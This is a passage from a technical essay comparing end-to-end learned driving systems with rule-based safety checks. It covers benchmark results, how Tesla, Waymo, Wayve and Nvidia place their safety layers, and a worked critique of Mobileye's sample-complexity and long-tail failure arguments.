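The human drivers score 94.8, and the best version of Xiaomi's camera-only planner scores 95.3. This makes it one of the first end-to-end systems to beat the human score, but it did not do so by driving more safely. The human drivers have perfect marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and lose almost all their points on progress, where they get 87.5. Xiaomi's planner gets 92.5 for progress but only 99.2 for avoiding collisions, 99.4 for staying on the road and 97.3 for time to collision. (The human drivers also have an advantage, because the recorded traffic was reacting to them.)

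RiSE-Drive scores 94.2, against 93.1 for the planner it builds on, so weighing the worst outcomes seems to help a little. SafeDrive scores 91.6, with 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes. At four seconds each, the scenes total 13.5 hours, so SafeDrive collides about once every 13 minutes. This does not estimate its crash rate on the road, because NAVSIM favours difficult scenes and does not let the planner revise its plan. Even a perfect score over 13.5 hours would be almost no evidence that a system could meet a target of 50,000 hours between accidents.

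NAVSIM's second version includes a harder test, navhard, which adds simulated scenes in which the car has ended up in a slightly different position. According to *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), navhard multiplies the score for each real scene by the average score for the simulated scenes that follow, so the results are much lower than the first version's and not comparable with them. Xiaomi's best result on navhard is 57.1, while a planner that follows hand-written rules and receives exact positions instead of camera images scores 56.6.

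### Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive: familiar and unfamiliar hazards

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult event. A model can do well on NAVSIM and much worse on Bench2Drive. SafeDrive scores only 66.8, compared with 85.1 for SimLingo. The strongest results are now close to the maximum. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score of 94.5 for TransFuser v6 on its own, with 99.0 per cent of routes completed successfully.

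These results are weaker evidence of how models handle new situations, because models usually train on the same types of event. A newer version of Bench2Drive keeps these types but changes the routes. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AutoMoT model's score fell from 89.7 to 84.3 on the new routes, and the share of routes it completed successfully fell from 75 to 66 per cent. SimLingo and TransFuser++ did slightly better on the new routes than on the original ones, so new routes alone do not seem to cause a general decline.

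Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes that share the same road and traffic but differ in their hazards. One route in each pair has a hazard of a kind familiar from CARLA, and the other has an altered version, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. The difference between a model's scores on the two routes measures how much it depended on details of its training. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine driving score and success rate in a harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the lower of the two.

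| Model | Bench2Drive driving score | Fail2Drive, familiar | Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.8 | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 (receives exact positions) | 92.4 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| TransFuser v6 | 94.5 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4% |

The seven learned models in the original study lost 16.3 per cent on average, and their success rate alone fell by 22.8 per cent. TransFuser v6, a later model, does better than that study's camera and lidar models on both halves of the test but loses about the same proportion. BridgeDrive, the best learned entry without a guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues list from the public leaderboard in July 2026, scored 78.3 on the unfamiliar routes, a loss of 16.1 per cent.

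The loss varied widely between hazards. Among the four models that drove well on familiar routes, it was only 7 per cent when they had to slow or stop for something that looked different. It was 54 per cent when they had to do something unusual, such as wait at a completely blocked road or stay behind people walking in the lane. When a large wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, all four fell from nearly 100 to zero. One of them was TransFuser++, which has lidar and so had measurements of a solid surface ahead.

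Better perception would not solve all of this. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet it had the largest loss of the seven. At one type of roadworks, it scored 100 with the traffic cones in place and zero when the cones were removed but the large warning sign remained. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to any obstacle in its way.

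Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested a hand-written program that receives exact positions, and it lost only 1.7 per cent. They had extended the program for these scenarios, so the result shows that the routes are solvable, but not that hand-written rules are better at handling hazards their programmers did not foresee.

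## Which parts learning replaced: world model, planner or safety rules

Benchmarks such as Fail2Drive mostly test research models. Companies that put learned driving on public roads reveal less about their systems, but their technical statements show roughly what each has replaced. Tesla, Waymo, Wayve and Nvidia all use a neural network to choose the path, so the planner is the part that learning has replaced most widely. Learning has only partly replaced the explicit world model. Waymo's cars still list the objects around them and use the list to check their plans, while Tesla's network can produce such a list but does not need it to drive. The safety rules are the hardest part to judge. Waymo and Nvidia both describe a separate check on the learned planner, but too little public evidence exists to tell whether Tesla or Wayve has one that does more than brake in an emergency.

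### Tesla

Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Full Self-Driving in a live stream in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk's claim that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had basically none of it. Version 12 had no code instructing it to slow down for speed bumps, leave room for cyclists or stop at a stop sign. Musk called the deleted code the "explicit control stack", so most of it was probably planning code. Tesla seems to have removed the traffic rules too, because engineers had written them into the same code.

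During the drive, the car almost ran a red light and Musk had to intervene. Either the car misread the light, or nothing in this early version could override the network's output. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, versions 13 and 14 added audio input and reasoning over several seconds, and the latest version may combine several models.

Maps have not disappeared. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, lists maps and navigation among the network's inputs, along with camera video, audio and the car's own motion. (A profile published with the talk mentions that Tesla uses no high-definition maps, so these are presumably ordinary road maps.)

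Each car has two computers that run copies of the network and cross-check each other. If one fails, the other can drive. This protects against broken hardware, but two copies of a network that receive the same images will tend to make the same bad decision.

Automatic emergency braking is the best evidence that a separate system can still override the network when its driving seems about to end in a crash. Tesla's *Article 39* is the safety evidence the company assembled for approval in Europe, named after a provision of EU law for technology that does not fit existing rules. It reports that in North America in 2025, emergency braking activated 31 times per million miles on highways while Full Self-Driving was on, and 56 times per million on local roads, or about once every 28,000 miles across all roads.

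It is unclear how Tesla builds its emergency braking. According to the profile of Elluswamy, the end-to-end system enabled emergency braking for crossing vehicles, which suggests that the braking function is not fully separate from that system. Emergency braking is also no substitute for RSS, since it acts only when a collision is imminent.

Tesla describes keeping a safe distance as one of the "natural emergent properties" of learning from good human drivers. It also says the way its network chooses a path is incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations". The planner is therefore unlikely to contain a distance formula like RSS's, but there could still be a check outside the planner. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved the system, says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information that it cannot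 always publish, so RDW may know whether such a check exists.

In *ADAS L2 developments*, RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) give a more general reason for the missing rules. They write that end-to-end systems sometimes "cannot practically be bound by specific limits". The obstacle can't be purely technical, since a few lines of code could cap the sideways acceleration that any network requests. But a fixed cap can be wrong for the situation, for example when a sharp swerve is the only way to avoid hitting someone. Tesla asked for an exemption from a cap on sideways acceleration.

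In supervised cars, the driver can always overrule the network. Tesla's taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas have no driver, and neither of Elluswamy's talks describes a hand-written rule that overrules the network instead.

### Waymo

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has a reputation for relying on hand-written rules, but its planner is now a learned one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three parts:

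- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and quickly locates the objects around the car.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be clear, but this part can still prompt the car to turn around.
- The world decoder uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do, produce a map and generate the car's path.

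Waymo's system also counts as end-to-end because engineers train its parts together, as in UniAD. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes this point to challenge the usual contrast between Waymo and Tesla.

The parts of both Waymo's and Tesla's systems pass each other learned strings of numbers, but Waymo's also pass a compact, explicit description of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. The car can use this description to check its plans while driving. The description also makes simulation more efficient and gives engineers specific outputs to grade during training.

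Learning has changed even this description. Programmers used to decide what to record about each vehicle, such as its type, speed and whether it was signalling. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs, so the system learns how best to represent each object. Waymo's engineers still decided that the system should represent the world as objects, which is the kind of built-in structure Sutton warned against.

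High-definition maps also remain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares them to a memory that helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads. The car treats the map as one more input, which frees computing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer checks every path the learned planner proposes. According to Waymo, the layer compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates.

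Waymo has more driverless experience than most companies, so this deserves some weight. But neither of its posts gives the results of the comparison or how often the layer rejects a plan. Axios also points out that the safety standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour a company with a long head start.

### Wayve

The system Wayve describes is the closest to a pure end-to-end design. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interviewer summarized it as sensor inputs, motion output and a gigantic neural network in the middle. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, agreed that this was right "at a very simple level". Erez Dagan, the company's president, told Auto Express that other systems, unlike Wayve's, first build a full description of the surroundings and then add another layer to make decisions.

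Kendall added that Wayve cannot simply "pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away", and that the architecture itself has to be safe. A Wayve diagram that Understanding AI examined includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the writer could not find out how it works or what it does. In 2024, Wayve described an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem and said it uses simulated data to improve the subsystem's internal representations. If the two are the same component, the safety expert sub-system is at least partly learned.

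Carmakers can also add a safety system from another supplier. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* describes a package that combines Wayve's driving software with active safety software from the chipmaker Qualcomm. Active safety normally includes emergency braking, so these cars would probably have a separate emergency system whatever Wayve's network contains.

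In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, the engineering consultant Dickmann (2025) moved from scepticism to cautious optimism after riding in one of the company's development cars, and thought Wayve had solved a surprising number of hard problems. A good ride is evidence about the planner, but it reveals little about any safety rules that can veto its plans, because they may never have had to act.

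### Nvidia

Nvidia offers both research models and a finished driving system. Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model for researchers, with 10 billion parameters. It takes in video and shows the reasoning behind its decisions. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, Nvidia released it with a simulator and more than 1,700 hours of driving data. The finished system, Drive AV, debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, according to Nvidia's product page.

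In Nvidia's Drive AV, an end-to-end system does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" provides redundancy and guardrails, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Constellation Research reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, listed the parts as Alpamayo, classical driving tools, a policy and safety evaluator, and the Halos safety operating system.

A classical planner needs a sensing state to work from, so Nvidia's car probably has two world models, an explicit one for the classical software and a learned one inside the end-to-end network. If so, Nvidia has kept more of the old design than the other three companies, although the old software no longer does most of the driving.

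The word "classical" alone is not evidence that the guardrails include a formal safety model. They could plausibly include Nvidia's own formal check, the Safety Force Field, but "classical" could also refer to simpler functions, such as emergency braking and limits on speed.

### The four systems compared

| Company | Explicit sensing state or map? | Who chooses the path? | Separate rule or emergency system with a veto? |
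|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Maps are an input; objects and road edges are optional outputs | One neural network | Automatic emergency braking. **Undisclosed:** how it works, and whether driverless cars have further checks |
| Waymo | Yes: objects, road layout and high-definition maps | A learned decoder | Yes, a validation layer that is partly learned. **Undisclosed:** its exact limits |
| Wayve | No full description before the decision | One neural network | A "safety expert sub-system"; Qualcomm's active safety software in one package. **Undisclosed:** what the subsystem does |
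| Nvidia (Drive AV) | Probably, in the classical stack | An end-to-end system | Yes, a parallel classical stack; its exact limits are unclear |

The planner column shows the clearest change. The world model column is less clear because a car can have a sensing state that it doesn't use for driving. The safety rules column is the least certain, partly because companies can move a rule out of the car without abandoning it.

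### A sensing state used only in training

Engineers can use the sensing state to train the network without using it in the driving decision. Xiaomi, for example, trained a camera-only network to copy one that receives exact positions. Guan and colleagues trace this approach to an earlier project, Learning by Cheating.

Another way is to train the network to detect objects as well as to drive. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) use the example of tractors to explain why this helps. Suppose a tractor appears somewhere in one video clip in 1,000, but directly in front of the car in only one in 100,000. A network that learns only from steering and braking learns little from a tractor at the side of the road, because the tractor does not affect the driving. A network that must also detect every vehicle learns what tractors look like from 100 times as many clips.

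They suspect that this is the real purpose of the objects on Tesla's display, and why Tesla bought 2,000 lidars, which could supply accurate positions for training. They are Tesla's competitors and are guessing from outside the company, but Elluswamy did say in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* that the extra outputs can help the network predict the correct controls.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a research system that compresses all the camera images into a small set of learned codes without imposing any geometry on them. Guan and colleagues describe another, World4Drive, which learns to plan without human labels for perception.

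A practical way to classify these systems is by whether anything else in the car uses the list of objects. By Elluswamy's account, deleting Tesla's list would not change the controls, so learning has replaced the sensing state as a step in driving, even if it was useful in training. Waymo keeps the sensing state because its validation depends on the list.

Engineers could pass Tesla's optional outputs to an RSS check. The check would depend on the accuracy of those outputs, which Tesla has presented mainly as a debugging tool. For example, if a car parks too close to another, engineers can look at the 3D reconstruction to see whether the network misjudged the gap. Elluswamy's claim that this kind of inspection can provide guarantees about rare situations is too strong, because a network can detect an obstacle correctly and still plan to drive into it, as TransFuser++ did.

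### The rolling stop

In the 2023 demonstration, the Tesla slowed at a stop sign, rolled over the painted line and drove on. Elluswamy, who was in the car, explained that only 0.5 per cent of people actually stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. A network that imitates people will therefore learn to roll through. Kothari reports that Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. According to Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, Tesla did this by removing rolling stops from the training data.

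In a hand-written planner, the rule for stopping would be a short piece of code that stops the car before the line. With a learned planner, a similar rule can go into the program that selects video clips for training, which keeps a clip only if the car's speed reached zero. Someone still has to define what counts as a stop. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe this as hand-written code moving from the car into data preparation, where they think bugs may be harder to find.

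A small error in the filter could do a lot of damage. At Tesla's rate, a million clips of drivers at stop signs would include 5,000 full stops and 995,000 rolling stops. A filter that wrongly keeps just 1 per cent of the rolling stops lets through 9,950 of them, so two thirds of the remaining clips show the wrong behaviour. For 99 per cent of the clips to be correct, the filter can wrongly keep only about one rolling stop in 20,000. Engineers could also give the correct clips more weight in training, but they would have to identify them first.

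Moving the rule also changes when it applies. A filter operates before training, and nothing in the finished car has to check that the speed has reached zero. A network that has seen only perfect stops may still roll past a sign that is half hidden by a tree. (The car in the demonstration failed to stop even so, if Tesla had already retrained it by then.)

Rules learned from data are also harder to change than hand-written ones. Teslarati, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reported that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to creep through stop signs as people do. If they had allowed it, Tesla could have changed a hand-written planner by editing a few lines. With version 12, it would have had to choose different clips, retrain the network and test it again.

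In its European application, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to match the surrounding traffic. Regulators made the company filter out what most drivers do at stop signs, but Tesla wants regulators to accept the human habit on speed. Someone has to decide which human habits the car should copy, even if the decision appears nowhere in the car's code.

### Rules in the reward and in testing

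Rules can also enter through reinforcement learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step method. A network first learns to imitate good human drivers. It then trains on rare and dangerous cases, many of them simulated, and is rewarded for larger safety margins, smooth driving and needing less human intervention.

Engineers could use the RSS distance itself as the margin in such a reward. They would subtract points whenever the gap falls below d_min, keeping the formula's response time and braking values. The full formula would then be only one of several terms in the reward. If the network gains one point for each second it saves and loses five for each breach, it scores best by cutting in whenever a breach saves more than five seconds. A higher penalty would make breaches rarer, but the RSS proof still wouldn't apply, because the trained network isn't guaranteed to obey the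 formula in situations that training did not cover.

Waymo trains its planner with a simulator and another learned model, the Critic, which supplies part of the reward. The Critic checks for faults ranging from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. People's judgement of good driving therefore reaches the planner through the Critic, and engineers then compress the planner into a smaller model that fits in the car. Each step can lose or distort part of the original rule.

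Companies can also use rules to test software before release. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers running a new version in the background on existing cars and ranking its planned paths by safety and comfort. A written distance limit would work well in such a test. It could keep a company from releasing a bad version, but it could not block the software's bad decisions after release.

### A safety check that is itself learned

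Waymo's validation layer is harder to classify. In one post, the company calls it "AI-based" and says it uses techniques like reinforcement learning, with reasoning inspired by generative AI, but also refers to hard physical constraints and traffic laws.

People may have written the limits, with a learned model estimating whether a path will break them. A rule against hitting anyone is easy to write, for example, but applying it requires predicting where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. In this case, the safety specification would still be hand-written, and learning would have replaced only part of the checking. Alternatively, the network may have learned from examples which paths to reject. Its specification would then exist only in its weights, like a learned planner's criteria for good driving. Waymo's wording fits the first possibility better, at least for the physical limits, but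 does not rule out the second for traffic laws, many of which require judgement.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but in 2025 the company described a decoder that both generates the paths and produces signals for validating them. Both can be true if the layer runs separately but uses some of the same information as the planner. In that case, neither the planner nor the layer would account for a cyclist missing from that shared information.

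RSS has the same weakness because it also depends on what the perception system detects. But anyone with the agreed braking values and a log of the positions and speeds can repeat the RSS calculation and see whether the car should have braked. They would need Waymo's network to repeat a learned check.

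## Mobileye's argument for compound AI

Mobileye wants to keep written formulas such as RSS in the car, along with the sensing state those formulas need. Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the company's chief technology officer, argue for a compound AI system, in which engineers connect several learned and hand-written parts through interfaces they design.

Mobileye is also defending a product. Its technology is in more than 230 million vehicles, according to its *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), and it competes with Tesla and Wayve. Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the company also plans a taxi service that would compete with the carmakers it supplies. Anyone can check the mathematics below, but Mobileye's estimates of its rivals' failure rates need more caution.

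### Neither sufficient nor necessary

In 2023, while Tesla was preparing its single network, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued that such a network is neither sufficient nor necessary for a self-driving car.

Mobileye judged whether an approach was sufficient by its transparency, controllability and mean time between failures (MTBF). Transparency matters most for planning, where the company wants regulators to have a say in trade-offs such as how fast to pass a row of parked cars. It could not see how a regulator would dictate the exact behaviour of an end-to-end system in every situation.

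They use "controllability" to mean that engineers who can reproduce a mistake should be able to fix it immediately without making the car worse elsewhere. Retraining can damage abilities a network already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. They cite evidence that GPT-4 deteriorated while OpenAI was trying to improve it.

Mobileye accepted that huge amounts of data and computation might produce a high enough mean time between failures (MTBF), but thought it unlikely, partly because the best language models still made embarrassing mistakes. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so that comparison is now weaker, and driving data are better evidence.

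Mobileye called a single giant network overkill, noting that small specialized models were beating much larger ones at some tasks and that developers were connecting language models to ordinary code.

Alex Kendall of Wayve answered similar objections in his interview with Sequoia Capital. He thinks engineers now have good tools for understanding how a network reasons, and that it is naive to expect to trace each outcome of a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code. One large network also spreads its cost over many products. Wayve first drove in Tokyo, in a Nissan, four months before it gave journalists rides there.

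Kendall's answer on transparency covers explaining a decision after the event, but it doesn't give a regulator a way to set a limit beforehand, so this part of Mobileye's case holds up. However, this argument only requires a written limit somewhere in the car, and a single network with a separate check on its output could also meet that requirement. The Tokyo example shows that Wayve can adapt quickly, but it doesn't show that its system rarely fails.

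### Bias, variance and the rare vehicle

In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz restated the disagreement in terms of two kinds of error. Bias is error that remains because a system cannot fully represent reality. Variance is error on new examples that occurs because the system has fitted its training examples too closely. Forcing all information through a sensing state adds bias, since that state may omit something important, but it reduces variance because the system has less to learn. End-to-end driving avoids that bias but needs far more data to reduce variance.

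They concede that the contrast is not absolute. A network has to fit on the car's computer, which limits what it can represent, and a compound system can include a part that bypasses the sensing state. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla thinks the engineered interfaces have greater drawbacks than Mobileye admits. In the post that qwagrox reprints, he calls the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined, and prefers training that can correct the whole network at once.

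In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) tried to work out how much data the abstractions save. They started with testing. As with test driving, engineers need on the order of 1/ε examples to distinguish a system that fails in a fraction ε of cases from one that fails twice as often. Training the system is likely to take several orders of magnitude more examples.

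Engineers can do better if a failure requires two things to happen together. For instance, the car fails to avoid another vehicle if that vehicle is in a dangerous position (D) and the detector misses it (M):

P(failure) = P(D) · P(M | D)

The paper then assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than vehicles in general, so that P(M | D) ≤ P(M). Dangerous vehicles are close and therefore look large. Rare types, like the tractor in the later version of the example, also appear at the side of the road much more often than directly ahead. It follows that

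P(failure) ≤ P(D) · P(M)

Suppose that one image in 1,000 contains a vehicle in a dangerous position, and that the detector misses a vehicle somewhere in one image in 100,000. The bound is then one failure in 100 million images. About 300,000 images without a miss would establish the detector's figure with 95 per cent confidence, whereas testing the whole system directly would take 300 million. Each further condition that a failure requires multiplies the saving, which is why the paper calls the difference exponential. (Misses by separate sensors can serve as such conditions.)

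The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which may be wrong in the cases that matter. A vehicle is sometimes in the car's path because something has gone wrong, as when an overturned lorry lies across the lane with its roof towards the camera. If the detector misses one in 100 of the vehicles in dangerous positions, the system fails in one image in 100,000, a thousand times the bound. Checking the assumption directly would take 300,000 images of dangerously placed vehicles, and collecting that many from ordinary driving would take 300 million images. The saving therefore disappears unless engineers can find or stage those scenes separately.

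The paper's bound for the whole car also includes a remainder, the probability that the car fails even though every part worked correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume this is close to zero and give an exploding tyre as an example of such a failure. But bias also belongs in the remainder. If the sensing state has no entry for a wobbling load, the detector and the planner can both work as specified while the car drives into anything that falls off.

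More recent theory, which is not about driving, shows that labelling intermediate steps can greatly reduce the amount of training data needed, but by how much depends on the problem. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers systems that reach an answer by repeating a learned step. If the training examples include every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on how many steps there are. If they include only the final answer, the number grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs cases where the final answer is so simple that learning it takes no examples, while learning the step takes many.

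Tesla's optional object outputs can provide some of this saving in training but not in testing, because the network's planned path doesn't have to depend on the objects it detects.

### Code that moves into the data

Tesla's removal of rolling stops from its training data is Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's main example of hand-written code that moves instead of disappearing. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, their slide presentation from about late 2024, makes the point more generally. A network that learns the path a human would most likely take ranks what is "common & incorrect" above what is "rare & correct", so it will also copy drivers who push into a queue.

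Tesla does not seem to dispute that the data need selecting. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as saying that the fleet supplies the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and that data pipelines select the most valuable samples. He still thinks that a network can learn human values from examples better than engineers can write them down.

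The disagreement is therefore about whether it is easier to write a good rule or to select good examples. I expect the answer to vary with the task. Selecting examples is probably easier for the puddle in Elluswamy's talk, where a rule would need many exceptions, but harder for a full stop, where the rule takes one line of code. Selection also has a large effect on results. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding random ones.

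Mobileye has the same kind of offline code. Its labelling software locates every object using later frames of the recording and an expensive lidar that customers' cars don't need. A bug in that software can cause the same error in every car.

### Calculations that nobody needs to learn

When a user asked ChatGPT to multiply 3,456 by 3,678, it wrote a short Python program and reported the result. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz propose a similar approach for cars. Where an exact formula exists, as for an RSS distance or the time until contact, they see no reason to train a network to learn it from examples. A network trained on few examples of hard braking at 130 km/h has to extrapolate the stopping distance from slower cases, while the formula already accounts for braking distance growing with the square of the speed.

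The analogy is right about the arithmetic, though the formula still depends on inputs the car has to estimate, such as the road's grip. However, ChatGPT controls when to use the calculator and what to enter, whereas in Mobileye's design the formula can override the planner. The analogy therefore supports giving a learned planner access to a distance formula, but letting the formula override the planner has to be justified on safety grounds.

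Kendall objects in general to joining a rule-based stack to a learned one, saying it often produces "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity. He gave no measurements in the interview, and his company competes with Mobileye for the same carmakers.

### A thousand rare failures

Mobileye's argument about rare failures starts from a hypothetical system that fails only once in a million hours. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suppose that 1,000 types of situation cause its failures, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To reach its target of one failure in 10 million hours, the company has to eliminate 900 of these types. They also assume that a million cars each drive an hour a day, and that whenever one meets a failure, engineers retrain the network and fix that type without creating others.

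The fleet drives a million hours a day, so at first it has one failure a day. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that removing 900 types of failure takes around three years (900 days is closer to two and a half).

Their own assumptions imply a much longer time, because failures become rarer as engineers fix them. With n types left, the fleet meets one every 1,000/n days on average. The expected total is the sum of these waits as n falls from 1,000 to 101:

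1000/1000 + 1000/999 + … + 1000/101 ≈ 2,298 days

That is more than six years. The first 500 types take 693 days, and the last 100 take almost as long, 691 days.

The wait is inversely proportional to the size of the fleet, which favours Tesla. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a vendor's blog post, reports that cars using Full Self-Driving cover 35 million miles a day. At 30 mph that is about 1.2 million hours, close to the figure for the fleet in the example. If Tesla could use all the driving its fleet does each day, which is 500 years or 4.4 million hours, the wait would fall to about 525 days. But people presumably do much of that driving, and it reveals the software's mistakes only if the software runs in the background.

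Other assumptions change the answer even more:

| Assumption | Time to make failures ten times rarer |
|---|---|
| One failure type found every day, as Mobileye assumes | 900 days |
| Encounters become rarer as engineers fix types | 2,298 days |
| The same, with five times as many cars | 460 days |
| The same, but half of the fixes create a new type | About 4,600 days |
| The same, but each fix also removes two related types | About 770 days |
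| A million types at 10⁻¹² per hour each | About 6,300 years |

Every row starts from the same failure rate, so measuring that rate does not show how long the work will take. If one type instead caused nine tenths of the failures, the fleet would find it in about a day. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows the structure of the long tail and that their example could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. They conclude that relying on data alone is too risky.

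The best reply is that a good network does not need to have encountered every situation. Kendall says that each drive contains something new, so the car must be able to reason about things absent from its training data. He described a Wayve car that nudged forward at a blocked junction until it could see. If what a network learns in one situation applies to many others, the real process is closer to the 770-day row or better. Results on the unfamiliar hazards in Fail2Drive suggest that such learning transfers only partly, at least in research models.

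Kendall also concedes part of Mobileye's point. He says the present approach would reach full autonomy with unlimited training data, but that the system would then be little more than a lookup table, and that this route is not economically or technically feasible. He proposes learning more from each example, partly with world models that recombine real data into new scenes.

### What more data has achieved

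Public studies confirm that more data helps, with diminishing returns. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a simple network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured the distance between where the network predicted the car would be in three seconds and where the human driver went. They estimated that reducing this error by 1 per cent from its level with the largest dataset would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and reducing it by 5 per cent would take about 273,000. Based on their fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7 per cent.

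Much of that limit came from the network's size. A larger version reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. This result fits the concession that a network too small for its task has its own bias, but it also supports the case for scaling networks and data together.

The closed-loop results were worse. On simulated motorways with little traffic, the distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at around 1 km after 256 hours of training data. Neither changes to the training images nor a larger planning component helped. Naumann and colleagues partly blame compounding errors. Their network used single moments with no history and learned only by imitation, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of Tesla's or Wayve's systems.

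Other studies have found more encouraging results. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* cites a study by Baniodeh and colleagues in which open-loop and closed-loop scores agreed more closely. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that training a network to predict future scenes as well as actions increases the benefit of extra data.

Tesla's progress is the most direct test of Mobileye's forecast. In May 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cited about 300 miles between critical interventions, from a website where Tesla owners log their drives. They converted this to roughly 10 hours, one-millionth of the 10 million hours they discuss with carmakers. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog analysis of the same website, gives about 1,950 miles for version 14 in June 2026. Basenor reports that in August 2026 Tesla claimed over 25,000 miles between driver interventions. According to Electrek, Elluswamy's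 standard for unsupervised driving is the human average of 700,000 miles between collisions.

| Figure | Miles | Hours at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' website, May 2024 | 300 | 10 |
| Owners' website, June 2026 | 1,950 | 65 |
| Tesla's claim, August 2026 | Over 25,000 | Over 830 |
| Elluswamy's bar | 700,000 | 23,000 |
| Mobileye's target | 300 million | 10 million |

According to the owners' figures, Tesla improved more than sixfold in two years. The blog estimates that the distance doubles about once a year. At that pace, Tesla would reach Elluswamy's bar in about eight years and Mobileye's target in about 17. But the trend is based on only six data points, all from volunteers. The average for version 14.1 was briefly 9,300 city miles in early drives, then fell as more data came in. I wouldn't rely on the trend for more than a year or two ahead.

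Tesla's figure is hard to compare with the others. Counting all interventions should give a shorter distance between them than counting only critical ones, but Tesla's distance is 13 times longer, so the company must be counting differently or measuring different drives. Tesla also reports no safety-critical events in 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities. Each test involved a feature such as a traffic light or a roundabout. If a car meets one such feature a minute, the tests show with 95 per cent confidence only that safety-critical events are at least about 1,300 hours apart on average.

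Tesla has therefore improved faster than one might have expected from Mobileye's 2024 slides, which called Tesla's progress incremental. It is still far from 10 million hours by any of these figures. But that target is more than 400 times as strict as Elluswamy's, so the companies disagree partly about how safe a car has to be before its driver can look away.

### Learning inside Mobileye's system

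Although Mobileye criticizes end-to-end driving, its current system uses a lot of learning. According to the slides, one network takes 32 camera images and outputs all the objects around the car, replacing an older chain of separate steps. Perception is thus end-to-end up to the sensing state.

Engineers still built structure into this network to reduce the computation it needs. The network divides each image into 300 patches, for a total of 9,600. In a standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, every patch exchanges information with every other, which makes about 92 million pairs. Mobileye routes the information through 32 "link" tokens per image, which reduces the number of pairs to about 1.4 million. The company reports that this part of the network runs about 100 times faster and is slightly more accurate. This is a small counterexample to the idea that built-in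 knowledge holds a system back, although Sutton's argument is about the long run.

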